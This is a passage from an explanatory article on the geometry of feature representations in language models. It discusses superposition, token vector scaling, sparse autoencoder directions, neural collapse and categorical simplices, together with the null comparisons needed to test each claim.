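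That comparison is too lenient because real vectors are spread unevenly across directions, which makes large cosines more common even without a polytope. A fairer null comparison uses random vectors whose frame operator has the same eigenvalues as that of the real vectors. One should also shuffle the labels to test whether an arrangement reflects meaning, and repeat the measurement on an untrained model to test whether training produced it.

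### Token vectors at the output layer

To predict the next token, a language model takes the inner product of its last hidden vector with each token's output vector, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its output vector as that feature's representation vector. They examined four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), GPT-2 (four sizes), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion).

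No token in these models had a vector of length zero, although the tokens far outnumber the dimensions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models represent every token in superposition. They scaled all the vectors to length 1, computed the cosine of every pair, and plotted the mean squared cosine against the model's width, m. The mean fell roughly as 1/m. They describe the data as quite noisy and did not fit a line to measure the exponent.

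Liu and colleagues modeled the loss on four text collections as C/m^α, where m is the model's width, plus a constant for each combination of model family and collection. They found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, and inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on another family, Chinchilla. Both are near the value of 1 that their toy model predicts, but wider language models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from those layers.

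Overlap affects loss less directly than in the toy model, because softmax replaces the ReLU. If the hidden vector points towards the correct token, a wrong token with score t adds e^t to the sum that determines the loss. For small t, e^t is about 1 + t + t^2/2. When positive and negative overlaps balance, the terms in t cancel and the squares remain, so the loss should also fall as 1/m. Liu and colleagues point out that the balance is imperfect in language. For example, both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", which draws their vectors together.

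### Why 1/m does not show an ETF

As in the large toy models, random directions also give an average squared cosine of 1/m. The integer conditions rule out an ETF with GPT-2's 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions. Even if one existed, its value would be only 1.5 percent lower, a difference far too small to see in noisy data.

Apart from a small contribution from each vector's product with itself, the mean square is the frame potential divided by n^2, which depends only on the eigenvalues of the frame operator. Any tight frame therefore gives about 1/m, even a useless one that puts about 65 tokens on each of 768 perpendicular axes. So the scaling shows that wider models spread their token vectors over proportionally more dimensions, but it shows little about how the vectors are arranged within them.

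The second row of the table would be more informative and requires only the mean and variance of the absolute cosines. Liu and colleagues computed both for each language model before combining them into the mean square, but they compared the variance with that of random vectors only in their toy models. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so even the full distribution of absolute cosines could not distinguish a digon from two tokens with the same direction.

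### Directions from sparse autoencoders

Tokens are at best a small part of what a language model represents. To look for other features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the hidden vectors of one layer. An SAE reverses the order of the toy model. It expands a hidden vector h into a much longer list of activations f_i, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector as

h ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + constant

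Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few activations nonzero. Each decoder vector d_i is an estimate of a representation vector.

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Under certain assumptions, networks trained for classification represent the underlying features through a linear map. Compressed sensing then gives conditions under which sparse coding can recover the features, and interpretability tests check the result. An earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), illustrates the linear map with a vision model. Adding the model's vectors for pictures of an elephant and a pink ball, then subtracting its vector for a ball, gave a vector that had a cosine of 0.92 with its vector for a pink elephant.

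This adding of vectors is evidence for superposition but does not determine the geometry. A linear map can place the features at almost any angles, provided they don't overlap too much for sparse coding to separate them. This constraint can be very weak. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's representation vector can be almost perpendicular to the vector that reads it out, and that two different features can have almost the same representation direction. Different features must be nearly perpendicular only when all these vectors have lengths near 1.

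An SAE has two directions for each feature, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. In the toy model the angle between them is zero, because the same matrix writes and reads the features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measured this angle across several families of SAEs and found medians of 24 to 50 degrees. The decoder vectors might therefore form a polytope that the encoder vectors do not.

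An SAE's training objective could also create structure that the language model lacks. The natural controls are two SAEs of the same kind, one trained on random data with the same covariance as the hidden vectors and the other on the activations of an untrained model. If a polytope comes from the language model, it should be much more common in the SAE trained on that model than in the controls, and it should reappear when that SAE is retrained from another random start.

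### Circles and clusters

So far, researchers have mostly found circles and clusters in the structure of SAE directions. For example, features for math and code lie in their own region of the space. Features that often activate together also lie close together far more often than they would if the geometry were random.

The best-known circles represent the days of the week and the months of the year. One of the researchers who found them described the search in a reply to Apollo Research's post on SAE geometry. The team grouped SAE features whose decoder vectors had high cosine similarity. For each group, they reconstructed the hidden vectors using only that group's features and plotted the result along its principal components. They inspected 500 groups from GPT-2 and about 2,000 from the larger Mistral-7B. Most had no obvious structure, and in Mistral-7B only the days and the months were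 clearly interesting.

This search was very unlikely to find the toy model's polytopes, because it grouped vectors with high cosine similarity, which point in similar directions, whereas the members of a digon or a triangle point away from each other. A search for polytopes would have to link features with large negative cosines. Another reply to the post noted that the circle of days is much less clear in the decoder vectors than in the reconstructed hidden vectors, and that individual features respond to several days with different strengths. The circle therefore comes partly from how the features combine.

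### Mendel's argument

Jake Mendel's 2024 Apollo Research post uses a thought experiment to argue that such structure lies outside the superposition hypothesis. Suppose you had a perfect SAE and wanted to explain a layer to someone. You could list the features in words and say that each hidden vector is a sum of a few feature vectors. If superposition were the whole explanation, the exact position of each feature vector would not matter. Any nearly perpendicular set would do, or at most you would have to specify the correlations between features.

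Mendel thinks that a copy of the layer built from this description would lack information that the model can use. It would not put the days of the week in order around a circle, and a two-dimensional map of its features would look random, whereas maps of real SAE features are full of meaningful neighbourhoods. The description could include the decoder matrix, but Mendel does not count a matrix as an explanation if nobody understands it. He also suspects that circles are only the most visible part of the structure, because they fit in two dimensions and were already familiar from networks that do modular addition.

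The search through thousands of groups is some evidence against that suspicion, although its author acknowledged that the method may have missed structure. Mendel left open whether the remedy is a collection of separate explanations, an addition to the superposition hypothesis, or a replacement for it.

The scope of the argument depends on what the hypothesis may include. One commenter considered a version in which only the total interference a feature receives matters, not its source, and judged it "pretty well falsified". Packing independent features is close to this version, since swapping two of them changes nothing. A later review of the post objected that specifying all the correlations would give "the entire game away", because they nearly determine the vectors. But how often features occur together is a different quantity from how their vectors overlap, and a theory has to derive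 the overlaps from the co-occurrence rates.

Work since 2024 has done this for some cases. The bag-of-words model produced circles of months from correlations in text, and Karkada and colleagues proved how these circles arise in word embeddings. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this kind of explanation to hierarchies of concepts. Mendel's argument is therefore strong against a packing of independent features but weaker against superposition with realistic correlations.

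### Eigenvalues of weight matrices

The spectral method can be applied to a matrix without interpreting its columns. For the token vectors of the smallest GPT-2, scaled to length 1, an ETF would have 768 eigenvalues of 65.4. Random directions would have eigenvalues spread between about 50 and 83. Blocks of small polytopes would produce several groups of equal eigenvalues, although unequal vector lengths would make the values within each group differ.

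The cloud of SAE features fits none of these patterns. Its eigenvalues follow a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers, so a few directions contain much more of the variation than the rest. This rules out both a single tight frame and evenly distributed random directions for the whole cloud, though some of the features could still form small polytopes.

Ivanov and colleagues caution that two models can have similar eigenvalues and still distribute their features very differently across the eigenspaces. Distinguishing such models again requires a list of features. They have confirmed only in toy models that the D_i add up to nearly m, and they say that nobody has yet directly measured whether each feature in a real model lies in a single eigenspace.

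The sum of the D_i would be a poor test for GPT-2's token vectors, because random directions would reach 98.5 percent of its maximum.

### Neural collapse

Some trained networks contain an ETF for a reason unrelated to a shortage of dimensions. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that when training continues long after a classifier has fitted its training data, the last-layer hidden vectors of each class converge to a single point. These points, measured from their common mean, form a regular simplex, which is an ETF. This is called neural collapse.

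Softmax explains why a simplex can be better than perpendicular vectors even when the space has enough dimensions for both. Adding the same amount to every class's score does not change the probabilities, so subtracting the average class vector from each one does not change the predictions. If the C class vectors are perpendicular with length 1, the subtraction turns them into a regular simplex, in which every pair has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). It also reduces their squared length to 1 − 1/C, which lowers the weight decay penalty.

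The simplices in the toy model form because sparse features have to share dimensions, but neural collapse can also produce simplices. One way to tell the two causes apart is to widen the layer and retrain. With enough dimensions, a triangle caused by interference should open into three perpendicular vectors, whereas a simplex caused by neural collapse should remain.

A language model cannot arrange its whole vocabulary as a simplex, because a simplex in m dimensions has at most m + 1 corners. A context can also have many possible next tokens. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes work that extends neural collapse to this case by treating next-token prediction as classification with several partly correct answers. That work recovers a similar geometry.

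### Simplices of categories

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) describe a different kind of simplex. They estimated vectors in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. In their account, categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of the simplex, and the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal".

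They prove that the vectors of k categories form a simplex if the model can give those categories any combination of probabilities. Setting the probabilities this freely requires k − 1 independent directions, and the result does not depend on limiting interference. They also use "simplex" loosely, for any k points that do not fit in fewer than k − 1 dimensions, even if the points are not equally spaced. Random points almost always meet this definition if the space has at least k − 1 dimensions.

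*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* reports null comparisons in which simplices also appeared. Five nonsense categories, each made of about a hundred unrelated objects, formed a simplex in Gemma. So did the animal categories when the researchers replaced the output matrix with an untrained one. Vectors for joy were nearly perpendicular to those for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine.

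Much of this comes from whitening, a linear transformation that Park and colleagues apply first to give the token vectors equal variance in every direction. If there were as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular. Suppose a, b and c are three such vectors of length 1, and represent any category containing them by their average. Then

(a + b + c)/3 · (a − (a + b + c)/3) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

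The category's vector is perpendicular to the difference between its member's vector and its own, whatever the three tokens mean. Gemma has fewer dimensions than tokens, but its 2,048 dimensions are enough for most pairs of vectors to be nearly perpendicular. Whitening also turns any centred set of vectors that spans the space into a tight frame, so such a set would always pass a test for tightness after whitening.

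The objection applies to only part of the original work. In their conference slides, Park and colleagues compare the cosines between concepts with distances in WordNet and with the cosines of shuffled vectors. This comparison addresses whether the geometry follows the hierarchy of meanings, a more specific claim than that a simplex exists.

### The search for interference-driven polytopes

No published study appears to have found polytopes that result from interference between features in a language model. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* contrasts the regular polytopes in the toy model with the circles and clusters in language models.

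Ivanov and colleagues give the example of features for marine biology and abstract algebra, which almost never occur together, so a model could reuse the same dimensions for both. In the simplest case, the two features would form a digon. Evidence of this arrangement would be many pairs of unrelated features with cosines near −1, far more than in random vectors with the same eigenvalues. Opposite meanings might also produce negative cosines, so one would have to check the features' activity to confirm that the pairs are unrelated and rarely active together.

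The theory of large toy models gives a reason to expect few antipodal pairs in language models. The smallest GPT-2 has about 65 tokens per dimension, even before counting other features, while antipodal pairs fit only two features per dimension. At that density, letting each feature overlap slightly with many others usually causes less loss than dropping all the features that don't fit into small blocks. Polytopes are more likely among a limited group of features that a model keeps apart from the rest, but current methods don't show where to find such a group.
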